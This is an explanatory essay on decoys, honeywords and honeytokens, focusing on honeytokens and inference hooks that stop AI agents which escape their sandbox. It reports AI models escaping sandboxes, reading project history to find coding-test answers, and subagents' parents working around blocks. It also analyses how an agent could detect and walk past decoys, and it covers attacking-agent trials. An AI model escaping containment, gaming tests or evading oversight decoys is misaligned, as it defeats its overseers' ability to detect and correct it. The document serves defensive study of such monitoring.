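| 5 | 20% | 62% | 88% |
| 10 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Decoys work well against an intruder who has to search through many logins, but poorly against one who needs only one login and picks it at random. An insider who already knows which login opens the database never touches a decoy, however many there are. A decoy that attracts intruders can do better than this. If every intruder tries the administrator's login first, and that login is fake, that one decoy is enough to catch them all.

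The rule for when to respond matters as much as the number of decoys. Voris and colleagues describe organisations restricting an account once its contacts with decoys pass some threshold, which protects employees who touch one by mistake. If the company waits for a second contact, the chance of catching the intruder who tries 4 of the 25 logins falls from 62% to 17%. One detection is enough only if the decoys are so far from ordinary work that the company is willing to act on a single contact.

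Adding decoys also adds false alarms. If somebody innocently touches each decoy once a year, 5 decoys cause 5 false alarms a year. To catch 95% of intruders who try only one login, the company would need 380 decoys beside its 20 real logins, and would get more than one false alarm a day.

### The loan experiment

In *Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens*, Shabtai, Bercovitch and colleagues (2016) gave participants a list of loans, some of them fakes planted as decoys, and the chance to divert loans improperly. People had difficulty telling computer-generated fakes from real records, which makes it practical to use large numbers of decoys. To the researchers' surprise, warning participants about the fakes did not change their behaviour, so the threat of decoys did little to deter them in this experiment.

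Decoys that do not deter people can still catch them, but the chance of catching someone depends on how many loans that person diverts. If one loan in five is fake, a person who diverts a single loan at random has an 80% chance of avoiding the fakes, while a person who diverts ten has only about an 11% chance. An employee who diverts one large loan and then stops is therefore much more likely to escape.

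### Honeywords

Password files are one place where 19 fakes for every real item are practical, because users never see the fakes. A website normally stores a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can still guess common passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. After finding one, the thief can log in just as the owner would, and nothing about the login looks suspicious.

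Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing k hashes for each account in random order. One comes from the real password and the other k − 1 come from fakes, which they called *honeywords*. A separate server, the *honeychecker*, stores only the position of the real password in each account's list. A login then works as follows:

1. The user types a password, and the website hashes it and compares the result with the k stored hashes.
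2. If nothing matches, the website rejects the login as an ordinary mistake.
3. If the seventh hash matches, for example, the website sends the account's name and the number 7 to the honeychecker.
4. The honeychecker compares 7 with the position it has stored. If the numbers agree, the login goes ahead. If they differ, somebody has typed a fake password, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

A thief who has cracked all k hashes but cannot tell which password is real has a 1/k chance of picking it. With k = 20, the thief gets in unnoticed 5% of the time and is caught the other 95%. The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 0.25%. A login attempt with a fake password is also strong evidence that somebody has stolen the whole file, so after one alarm the company can make every user choose a new password, which protects the accounts the thief has not yet tried.

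The 95% chance of catching the thief depends on convincing fakes. If 15 of the 19 are strings of random symbols and the owner's password is "fluffy2009", the thief can choose among the other five, which lowers the chance to 80%. Juels and Rivest therefore considered making fakes by altering the real password, for example by changing its last digits. This works less well if the digits mean something, such as the owner's year of birth. A thief may also be able to avoid the alarm by testing the candidates at another website where the owner uses the same password.

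Fakes that closely resemble the real password are easier to type by mistake. If 19 fakes differ from it only in the last two digits, they take up 19 of the 99 wrong endings, so a user who types a random wrong ending sets off the alarm about 19% of the time. Varying the last three digits instead reduces this to about 2%.

Someone who knows the real password can use the same resemblance to set off the alarm on purpose, by trying similar passwords until one matches a fake. If the company responds to every alarm by resetting everyone's password, one malicious customer can disrupt the whole site. The company could lock only the affected account after one alarm and reset the rest after alarms on several accounts, but this gives a real thief more time.

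The scheme also depends on the honeychecker staying separate. A thief who breaks into both the website's server and the honeychecker learns which passwords are real, which leaves the website only as safe as one with an ordinary password file. If the honeychecker goes offline, the website must either turn everyone away or skip the check and accept the fakes too. Juels and Rivest designed the honeychecker to do little more than store and compare numbers, and this simplicity makes both failures less likely.

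### Decoys in practice

CISA's guidance on decoys is the agency's first, as Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, recommended decoys particularly to organisations with little money or staff, since they can make their own honeytokens. CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA advises beginners to start with fake files and logins, connect them to monitoring tools they already own, and test them with simulated attacks. Luring intruders into a separate system to study them comes later, because it requires isolated equipment and skilled staff.

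In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) has not seen decoys required in major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies, and recalls earlier waves of enthusiasm that faded. The cost of the decoys is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The free Canarytokens that Zeltser recommends in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* let a company plant decoys without running any equipment of its own. But security teams lack attention to give them. In 2018 Josh Zelonis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, attributed companies' lukewarm interest to decoys being one more thing on the network to deal with. Zeltser advises adding decoys to projects that already have the team's attention, such as a review of how the company stores its passwords.

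## Using decoys to stop AI agents

The decoys described so far alert a person, who then has to act. That is fast enough to stop an employee who steals files over several weeks, but an AI agent may finish in two minutes, before anyone has opened the alert. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) describes a way for a decoy to stop the agent without waiting for a person.

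Decoys are meant to stop agents that go beyond their assigned task or leave their *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. An agent can do this without a hostile goal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have looked through a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

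Anthropic had already used a decoy string as a simple alarm. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its researchers wrote a prompt that got Claude to send an employee's login details to an outside address. When staff discussed the prompt on Slack, a workplace chat service, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text, but the string could not stop the agent.

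### How the block works

Each time an agent takes a step, such as opening a file, the program that runs it sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the contents of the file. The model then chooses the next step. An *inference hook* is a check that takes place just before the model processes such a request. Anthropic launched these hooks in August 2026, in *Inference hooks* (2026), so that companies could keep confidential data from reaching Claude. With honeytokens, the same check can stop an agent that has strayed:

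1. The company makes up a random string and adds it to a list on a checking server that it runs.
2. It plants the string somewhere the agent has no permission to go, such as a folder outside the sandbox.
3. The agent gets into that folder and reads the string, which becomes part of the conversation.
4. Before the model processes the next request, Anthropic sends the conversation to the company's server, which searches it for every string on the list.
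5. The server finds the honeytoken and refuses the request. The model never receives it, so the agent has no next step.
6. Anthropic records the refusal, and the company can investigate.

Suppose the billing agent gets into a folder that holds the database passwords and one honeytoken. If a single command returns everything in the folder, the checking server receives the real passwords and the honeytoken together, and the model sees neither. An ordinary decoy password would raise an alarm only when the agent tried to log in with it. By then, the model would also know the real passwords.

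The block lasts because the program sends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's technical guide, also called *Inference hooks*, explains that later requests still contain the refused text, so the server refuses them too. A person can remove the text or start a new conversation.

The hook blocks the agent's next step but cannot undo the one that triggered it. If a single command reads the honeytoken and deletes the backups stored beside it, the backups are lost. Honeytokens therefore need to be where an agent looks while it is still exploring, well before it takes an irreversible step.

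*Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the places where Anthropic suggests putting honeytokens, including folders outside the part of the file system that the sandbox shares, the stores where server software keeps its passwords, and network services outside the agent's task. A honeytoken can also be the name of a server on which no agent should ever run, so an agent that gets there reads it as soon as it checks which machine it is on. Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters. Eight random letters and digits allow about 218 trillion combinations, counting capitals separately, so harmless text will almost never contain the string by chance. The string should also be short, because programs often cut off long output before passing it to the model.

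If the company's checking server doesn't answer within a time limit, five seconds by default, Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through unchecked, depending on the company's settings. Letting requests through leaves agents without this protection whenever the server is down, while blocking them means that a broken server stops every agent in the company. Companies can first run the hook in a "shadow mode" that records what the server would have refused but blocks nothing, which would show how often agents touch honeytokens during legitimate work. The scan can miss a honeytoken that reaches the model in an altered form or through a service the hook does not cover.

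### Subagents and leaked honeytokens

An agent can hand parts of its task to *subagents*, each with its own conversation. If a subagent reads a honeytoken, the hook blocks the subagent, but the parent agent sees only that the subagent failed. Anthropic's researchers warn that the parent may then try to work around the error, so the free server program they released includes the honeytoken in the error message. If the parent passes that message to its model, the honeytoken enters the parent's conversation, and the hook blocks the parent too.

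The same feature could stop people who are doing nothing wrong. An employee who asks Claude to summarise the log of a blocked session would presumably be blocked too, because the log contains the honeytoken. The hook's settings let a company exempt employees in chosen roles. This would let investigators work, but it would also remove the check from their agents.

An outsider who learns a honeytoken could cause such a block on purpose. If a customer put one in an e-mail to the billing department, the billing agent would stop as soon as it read the message. Each company's honeytokens affect only that company's requests, so a leak cannot stop other companies' agents. The company can restore service by taking the exposed string off the server's list, and can then plant a new one. Using a different honeytoken in each place makes this easier, because the refusal shows which one leaked and the others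 can stay.

Claude once had a similar weakness that affected all its users. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a test string that Anthropic published so that developers could check how their software handled a refusal. Anyone could stop Claude by planting the string in text it was likely to read. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026. Honeytokens are safer because they are secret, random and specific to one company, but anyone who can read the place where one is stored can copy it.

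### What the replay measured

To test the method, Anthropic used recordings from Siren, an evaluation in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, usually with something outside to tempt them. The researchers replayed 1,753 recorded sessions and looked for honeytokens in what the model had read:

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| All recorded sessions | 1,753 |
| The agent escaped | 1,294 |
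| A honeytoken would have blocked a request | 1,209 (93% of escapes) |
| The agent escaped and no honeytoken would have blocked it | 85 (7% of escapes) |

In 11 of the 1,209 sessions, the model had seen the protected secret before the block. The honeytokens would have stopped the agent in time to protect the secret in the other 1,198 escapes, still 93% of the total. This is a high figure for a technique that takes so few resources. It is also evidence against the reasonable worry that an agent might go straight to its target and read nothing else on the way.

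The 74% share of sessions with an escape is not an estimate of how often models escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, even in scenarios designed to tempt them.

The 93% may not hold in an ordinary company. Anthropic's researchers had built the weak points into the sandboxes and knew what lay beyond each one. A company would fix any leak it knew about, so it has to guess where an escaped agent will go. The sessions also came from only 26 sandboxes, with about 50 escapes from each on average, so two sandboxes with badly placed honeytokens could account for all 85 misses. A company's own sandbox might be like those two. The researchers also recorded an escape only when a tripwire outside the sandbox went off, so the 1,294 escapes exclude any agent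 that got out without touching one.

The most serious limitation of the replay is that no model experienced a block or had learned to expect honeytokens. The researchers only worked out where blocks would have occurred. An agent that expects honeytokens might stay in its sandbox, which would be a success for the company. It might also read less, go only to places that honest agents use, or use each block to learn where the decoys are. A developer could test this by rerunning the sessions with working honeytokens, telling some of the models about them, and comparing the results.

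In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that attacking agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots on their own and 97% when their instructions explained how to recognise them.

### How attacking agents react to bait

Most other evidence on AI and decoys comes from agents told to break into a computer system. Two of the main trials come from the security companies Horizon3.ai and Tracebit. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

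Horizon3's trial, reported in *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), was a questionnaire. It gave 21 language models 174 samples of what an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Some samples contained a real weakness, some contained bait, and others were harmless. Each model marked the lines it would attack and the lines it classified as traps. The trial compared the models' answers with those of 47 people who had taken the same test in an earlier study.

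| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bait | 78.5% | 37% |
| Correctly identified a real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |

Every model took the bait more often than the average person. Obvious bait, such as fake passwords and keys, worked 83% to 100% of the time. Many models marked bait for attack even after recognising it. When a model had written in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still attacked 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote such suspicions in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but they took the bait at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

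When a decoy was near a real weakness, people chose the weakness 22% less often, but the AI models showed no significant change. Prinos and colleagues suggest that an AI attacker goes after both because it can do many things at once. They conclude that companies should use decoys to detect AI attackers and stop relying on decoys to distract them.

A questionnaire is weak support for that explanation, because a model loses nothing by marking a second line, whereas a real intruder who tries a suspicious password spends time and risks discovery. The security blogger hrbrmstr (*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, and that Prinos and colleagues themselves ask for tests on working agents. A model that calls something a trap and still marks it may also have taken the task to be listing everything an attacker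 could try.

Tracebit ran working agents. It built a copy of a company's systems on Amazon's cloud service, with real weaknesses and valuable data, and gave the agents an account with few permissions. The agents used a version of ARTEX, a free program that directs a team of AI agents in an attack and that criminals and spies had taken up within weeks of its release in July 2026. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* gives results for 59 runs with six language models. The agents touched a decoy in every run:

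| Model directing the attack | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached a target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

If the true chance of touching a decoy were below 95%, the chance of touching one in all 59 independent runs would be less than one in twenty. This estimate applies only to this attack program in this environment. ARTEX gives up stealth for speed and searches widely, so it would encounter many of the decoys a defender might plant. In one real intrusion, it produced 240 log entries while trying to take over a single server, which is far more for a defender to sort through than one decoy alert.

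The agents reached a target in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 runs without decoys. This drop can't be credited to ordinary decoys, because Tracebit also planted nine traps designed to waste an agent's time or mislead it, and let the agents continue after their first contact with a decoy. Cutting off each account at that point might have stopped some of the 11 successful runs. The response would have had to be quick, since the agent in the one successful GPT-5.6 Cyber run reached its target after about twelve minutes. Tracebit reports that without any decoys or traps, an agent needs 15 to 20 minutes to take over the whole environment.

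One of the nine traps, a fake security report that listed real weaknesses and called them decoys, offers evidence on whether AI attackers can be distracted. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, an October trial that tested the traps separately and together, some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving real targets alone. GPT-6 Astra did not, and reached its targets sooner with the report than without it. An earlier Tracebit experiment, which hrbrmstr contrasts with the questionnaire, found that merely telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. So working agents sometimes avoid suspected traps, although the models in the questionnaire mostly did not. The difference may come from the consequences a working agent faces, but nobody has isolated the cause.

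### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a university experiment that used decoys to trigger an automatic response. A language model read the code of a web application and planned decoys for it, including fake pages and fake passwords. A simple program then monitored each visitor. Once a visitor touched a decoy, or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

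| Attacker and tasks | Real application broken into, no decoys | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs in the middle row were valid, and each attacker tried each task once. The researchers developed the defence on the first set of tasks, so the 20 new tasks are the fairer test.

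In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX's attack worked, but on the copy. Rerouting the attacker protected the real application, and the decoys did not make ARTEX a worse attacker. For this protection to work, the program had to identify the attacker before a successful attack reached the real application. This was easy in the experiment because each attacker had its own entrance. On a public website, it would be harder to tell which requests come from the same visitor.

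Roh and colleagues had told the attackers to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of its 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly identified one decoy but presented another as real.

### Which results apply to a company's own agents

A company has more control over its own agents than over an intruder's. An intruder chooses the model and runs it elsewhere, so the company can close an account or reroute requests but cannot stop the model from generating its next action. With its own agents, the company can refuse the request to the model. It also knows which agent made each request, so it doesn't have trouble telling visitors apart.

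The finding that agents touch decoys when they search widely probably also applies to agents that have left their sandbox to finish a task, since they have to look around too. In the replay, honeytokens were in the path of 93% of such agents. These agents would also act as quickly as those in the attacks, which favours automatic responses over alerts that wait for a person.

The high rate at which models took obvious bait is less likely to carry over to a company's own model. In the trials, the models were following instructions to attack and lost nothing by being caught. A company's own model might expect its developers to retrain or withdraw it if they caught it, which gives it a reason to leave a suspicious file alone. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, tested a situation closer to this one. It placed opportunities for sabotage in four real software projects and gave models goals that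 conflicted with their developers', for instance through instructions or planted documents. Models that suspected a test usually behaved better, although some recognised the test and still misbehaved. Horizon3's advice to make bait conspicuous is therefore better suited to catching intruders than to catching a model that is trying to hide its misbehaviour.

A company's own agent may also have information about which accounts and files are in use, which ARTEX lacked at the start of each run. A billing agent that has worked in the same system for months, or can read its documentation, may be able to tell real logins from fake ones as easily as a dishonest employee can.

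Traps that mislead intruders can be harmful inside a company. For example, a false report that real servers are decoys might send an attacker away, but the company's own agents and employees could also believe it. A honeytoken in a forbidden folder doesn't give the agent false information about anything it needs for its work.

None of these trials covers misconduct that stays within an agent's permissions. If the billing agent attaches customer records to an ordinary e-mail, it never triggers a honeytoken, so catching this still requires a check on outgoing mail.

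## Keeping decoys from being recognised

An AI agent that knows about honeytokens can examine a password before trying it, to see whether it is a decoy. Attackers can recognise most common honeytokens without setting off an alarm, including 14 of the 20 types that Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues tested in *Honeysweeper* (2023). A decoy won't catch an intruder who recognises it, but intruders who merely expect decoys can still spend effort checking for them or give up real opportunities out of caution.

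*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes an August 2026 newsletter in which the economist Joshua Gans wrote that honeytokens "may punch well above their weight", because AI agents that fear getting caught will be more cautious if honeytokens might exist. The model Gans published in September is less encouraging, because a cautious agent also has a reason to check whether something is a honeytoken.

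### What a check is worth to the intruder

Suppose an intruder finds a password that may be real or a decoy. Using a real one gains the intruder 100, and using a decoy loses 300. If a share q of the passwords are decoys, using one without checking is worth on average

100(1 − q) − 300q = 100 − 400q

This is positive while fewer than 25% of the passwords are decoys, so the intruder acts below that share and stays away above it. (The 25% is the break-even catch probability for these stakes.)

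Now suppose the intruder can run a perfect check, which always reveals whether a password is a decoy. The intruder then uses only real passwords, which is worth 100(1 − q) on average. The value of the check is the improvement over what the intruder would have got without it:

| Share of decoys | Without a check | With a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 30 |
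| 25% | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 0 (stays away) | 40 | 40 |

When the share of decoys, q, is below 25%, the intruder would have acted anyway, so the check only prevents the losses on decoys, which are worth 300q. Above 25%, the intruder would have stayed away, so the check is worth the gains it makes safe to take, 100(1 − q). The check is therefore most valuable at exactly 25%, which means that a company that plants just enough decoys to make an intruder hesitate also gives the intruder the strongest reason to check.

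The same pattern appears in other decisions. *Motion Belief Action* (2026), a robotics paper, gives an upper limit on the value of an observation to anyone deciding whether to act. For equally informative observations, this limit is highest when the decision-maker is exactly undecided.

A check costs the intruder time and may attract attention, so the intruder will run one only if it is worth more than it costs. With the same gain and loss, the intruder behaves as follows:

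| Cost of a check | Acts without checking | Checks first | Stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Below 25% decoys | Never | Above 25% |
| 50 | Below 17% | 17% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 30 | Below 10% | 10% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 10 | Below 3% | 3% to 90% | Above 90% |

If a check costs the intruder 80, a company can deter the intruder by making 30% of its passwords decoys. If a check costs 10, more than 90% must be decoys, which means more than 180 for the company with 20 real logins. Checking probably takes little effort for many AI agents, which can read a system's documentation and compare hundreds of files in minutes. The company can make checking riskier by monitoring the places where an agent would check. For example, if the log of past logins shows which passwords are in use, the company can set an alarm on that log.

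Real intruders won't switch behaviour at such exact percentages. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models an attacker who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. Some such attackers would use a password without checking it even when 30% of the passwords were decoys, and the decoys would catch a few of them.

### When no alarm goes off

In Gans's model, alarms can fall to zero while the number of attacks on real resources stays the same, so counting alarms can be a misleading way to judge a system's safety. Suppose 20% of the passwords are decoys and 100 intruders each find one password. If checking whether a password is a decoy costs 80, none of them checks, so 20 set off an alarm and 80 use a real password. If the cost falls to 50, all of them check. The 20 who have found a decoy don't use it, so there are no alarms, and the other 80 still use a real password. Attacks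 on real resources would increase if the 20 went on to look for another password.

If an agent can recognise decoys, a lack of alarms is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is stealing passwords, and that a thief would have tried ten passwords by now. A thief who doesn't check for decoys has an 11% chance of avoiding them all, so if no alarm has gone off, the overseers can lower their estimate from 10% to about 1%. But if the thief would spot every decoy, no alarm would go off either way, and the overseers should leave their estimate at 10%.

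A lack of alarms can also mean that the decoys have deterred the intruder, which is what the company wants. The alarm log looks the same in either case, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as signs that somebody has misused a real password.

### Professional attackers who expected decoys

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested the effect of expecting decoys in the Tularosa study. More than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, took part in a two-day exercise on identical copies of a simulated network. Major, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, describe the four conditions:

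| | Told nothing about deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | Control group | Warning only |
| Decoys present | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |

The warning reduced contact with decoys. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (Turner, Guidetti and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's thesis, which counted alerts for scanning, probing and touching decoys. All three kinds of alert were significantly more common among attackers who faced decoys without a warning. The experimental condition explained about 18% of the variation in alerts, so much of the rest probably came from differences between individual attackers.

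But the decoys and the warning also slowed the attackers' progress against real machines. Major and colleagues report that attackers who faced decoys sent less data to real targets. Among attackers whom the network's sensors detected using EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows computers, those without decoys set off twice as many alerts on real targets as those with decoys. Attackers who faced decoys and had also received the warning set off the fewest. They also tried to use a compromised administrator account less often than the control group did. The warned attackers may have set off fewer alerts because they were stealthier, but that would not explain their slower progress.

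Attackers who believed deception was in use were more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration. In the loan experiment, by contrast, a warning about fake records had no effect. One possible reason is that professional attackers know what a decoy can do to them, while participants in a simulated loan task may not.

In Tularosa, telling attackers about decoys lost the defender some alarms but also protected real machines, whereas in Gans's example the defender only loses alarms. This is possibly because the red-teamers had no easy and reliable way to check whether a machine was a decoy, so their suspicion made them hesitate. An AI agent with better means of checking might not hesitate. The red-teamers' caution is more striking because they had little to lose from being caught.

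Warnings about decoys seem to affect AI agents too, as they did in Tracebit's earlier experiment. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested RedHerring, a system that plants fake weaknesses in software to waste the time of AI agents looking for real ones. When the model Qwen3.8-Flash was warned that code might contain decoys, it confirmed 37.2% fewer real weaknesses in code with decoys than it did, given the same warning, in code without them. The warning reduced the effort it spent on the fakes, but they still took up about 30% of the text it generated.

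The warning also lowered the number of real weaknesses the model found when there were no decoys. An agent that suspects decoys must either put effort into confirming each finding or dismiss some real ones. The test of warnings provides little evidence about whether a warned agent would avoid a honeytoken, because it used one model and RedHerring's decoys waste effort without raising alarms.

### Making the check less reliable

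Few checks are perfect. Let d be the share of decoys that a check correctly identifies, and f the share of real passwords that it mistakes for decoys. With 25% decoys and the same stakes as before, an intruder who uses only the passwords that look real gets

75(1 − f) − 75(1 − d) = 75(d − f)

A check that identifies 80% of decoys and never rejects a real password is worth 60. The company can halve that value either by making its decoys convincing enough that the check identifies only 40% of them, or by making real passwords look suspicious enough that the check wrongly rejects 40% of them.

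**Fitting decoys to the organisation.** *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that writes fake logins using a company's own names for its services, databases and teams. A decoy for a payments company might carry the name of its payments service instead of a generic administrator's name. Weinberg compared 32 tailored decoys with 32 generic ones, covering eight types of login at four imaginary organisations. Both sets imitated the correct format about equally well, but the tailored decoys scored 0.71 out of 1 for how well they fitted the organisation, compared with 0.40 for the generic ones. Simulated scanners flagged 13% of the tailored decoys and 39% of the generic ones.

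These results are weaker than they look. A set of rules, not people, produced Weinberg's "human acceptance" score, which rose from 6.2% to 100%. The rules largely rewarded company-specific words, which the program was designed to insert. The scanners were also simulated. Tailoring decoys is a sensible idea, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) offers some informal support for it, since online storage with plausible names and contents attracted more visits than obviously fake storage. Neither work measured how often a capable AI agent would recognise a tailored decoy.

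**Making real assets look like decoys.** Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, recommend "two-sided deception", which combines realistic decoys with real machines that show some of the usual signs of a honeypot. Skilled attackers often leave a machine alone if they suspect a trap, so a false sign can protect a real machine. Attackers also can no longer assume that any machine with that sign is a decoy. A theoretical study they cite, with two machines and one feature the defender could change, found only a small advantage. Honest users may also distrust a server that looks fake, so the company would have to tell its staff which signs to ignore without letting an intruder read the instructions.

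**Replacing decoys often.** An intruder with enough time can work out which objects are fake, but frequent replacement makes that knowledge outdated. Landsborough and colleagues compare this to a casino dealer shuffling the cards to defeat players who count them. A company that replaces its decoy passwords has to change its real ones too. If it replaces only the decoys every week, any password that has lasted a month is real. Replacement matters more for AI agents that keep notes between tasks, because one copy of an agent could record a decoy's location for the others.

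**Announcing decoys but hiding their locations.** In the game that *Beyond Best Response* analyses, the defender publicly commits to placing decoys at random. The attacker knows how likely each object is to be a decoy but not which ones are. This defence doesn't depend on keeping the whole method secret, which is unrealistic against a model trained on public text, but it gives up the benefit of surprise. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) points out that attackers tend to take decoys for real, even when they see contrary evidence, because most things on a network are real.

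An announcement deters better if the intruder believes it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* warns that suspecting a tripwire does not generally have the same effect as facing a known risk of the same average size. Suppose an intruder needs to use four passwords. If each has a 20% chance of being a decoy, the intruder has a 41% chance of avoiding every decoy. If the intruder instead thinks it equally likely that 40% of the passwords are decoys or that none are, the average is still 20%, but the chance of getting through rises to 56%. A company that relies on rumours would therefore deter this intruder less than one that proves it uses decoys, for instance by publishing old ones after replacing them.

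### Decoys that an intruder can simply walk past

An intruder can avoid decoys without recognising them. In the first trial in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small language model attacked a mock database. A debugging page that the developers had supposedly left open contained a real key. The model read the key and exported the records in six requests. It didn't visit any of the decoys nearby, because it had already found what it needed.

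Ghifiardi then put a decoy where the model had found the real key, and tested an even smaller model in 60 sessions:

| What the debugging page contained | Records exported | Attacker's access cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 |
| Nothing (page removed) | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent every theft in these sessions, but an attacker who failed at the debugging page could still try something else. The decoy let the system identify the attacker and refuse all its later requests. Ghifiardi had told the model about the page, so the 19 catches don't show how often an agent would find such a decoy on its own.

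Putting a decoy directly in an attacker's way can also trap honest agents. In a later trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key, but the agent visited the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi, who cut off access for only 15 minutes at a time, therefore recommends responses that the company can reverse. The agent did nothing malicious, but a company might still want to know that one of its agents uses keys nobody gave it.

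### The cost of deceiving a model

The drawbacks of decoys discussed so far are expense, effort and false alarms. There may be another when the possible intruder is the company's own model, because the overseers are planting false information for a system whose cooperation they may later need.

Supporters of decoys think the information they provide justifies using them. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a forum post, proposes traps for AI agents that have escaped human control. The traps include fake marketplaces that sell computing power without identity checks, server farms that look abandoned, and poorly secured connections to company systems that secretly record every visitor. An escaped agent would need computing power and might look for it in such places, so the traps could reveal an escape that the agent's developer had missed. Decoys inside a company can show what a model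 does when it thinks it has an opportunity to misbehave, which its answers to questions may not reveal.

The argument for restraint in using decoys comes from Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025). Finnveden wants developers to be able to make deals with AI systems that turn out to have different goals from theirs, for example by paying a model for evidence that it is misaligned. The model would have good reason to doubt such an offer, because its developers control what it sees and remembers and already test it in invented situations. A model that has found several planted files might reasonably conclude that the offer is another trap and say nothing.

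Finnveden nevertheless accepts honeypots, and gives two reasons why they need not destroy trust. First, developers can tell models that some of what they see about security measures is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call this deception and expects it to keep most of the benefit. This is also the policy of announcing decoys but hiding their locations, though Finnveden reaches it out of concern for honesty, not secrecy. Second, traps differ enough from negotiations that a simple rule can allow traps but forbid lying in negotiations. Finnveden worries more about open-ended experiments on AI behaviour, because researchers who put a model in every imaginable situation will eventually make it a false offer.

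Finnveden suggests three policies that would help a model tell a real offer from a fake one:

- Developers never deceive models about deals, or about situations closely resembling them.
- Developers choose a particular string of text and are always honest when it is present.
- Developers compensate models for harm they suffer by helping, especially if someone deceived them.

Under the first rule, a developer should not impersonate a well-meaning outsider who offers to help an AI, because a real outsider might want to make such an offer. The developer could still impersonate a criminal, since Finnveden sees no harm in making models distrust criminals. Most of the traps in the forum post would probably comply with this rule, but a fake charity for escaped AIs would not.

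Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into rules a company could adopt. A pair of "honesty tags" would mark statements the company vouches for. Only designated staff could use the tags, filters would remove them from customers' messages, and the company would publish a quarterly compliance report. The company could still use ordinary decoys, because they appear outside the tags.

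The draft acknowledges that the tags don't stop researchers from running an experiment in which a fictional company makes equally solemn promises and then breaks them. A model that knew of such experiments might suspect that the real policy was part of another one. Forethought therefore suggests that companies also promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. The draft exempts some tests of models that have to withstand any possible input. A model can verify only indirectly that its developer keeps the rest of the promise.

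Models may also learn how developers treated earlier models. *the hidden cost of our lies to ai*, another forum post, recounts that after the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, later models from other companies criticised him. Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose", although Meta had nothing to do with Sydney. This suggests that published stories about one model can affect what others write. It is much weaker evidence that a honeytoken at one company would make later models distrust their overseers, since Roose's articles were not about decoys and a hostile answer may only imitate hostile text.

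Honeytokens probably damage trust only slightly. A fake password in a forbidden folder deceives a model only about something it should not use, and a model that stays within its task never encounters it. False offers of payment or safety are more damaging, because they teach a model to doubt statements that its developers may later need it to believe.

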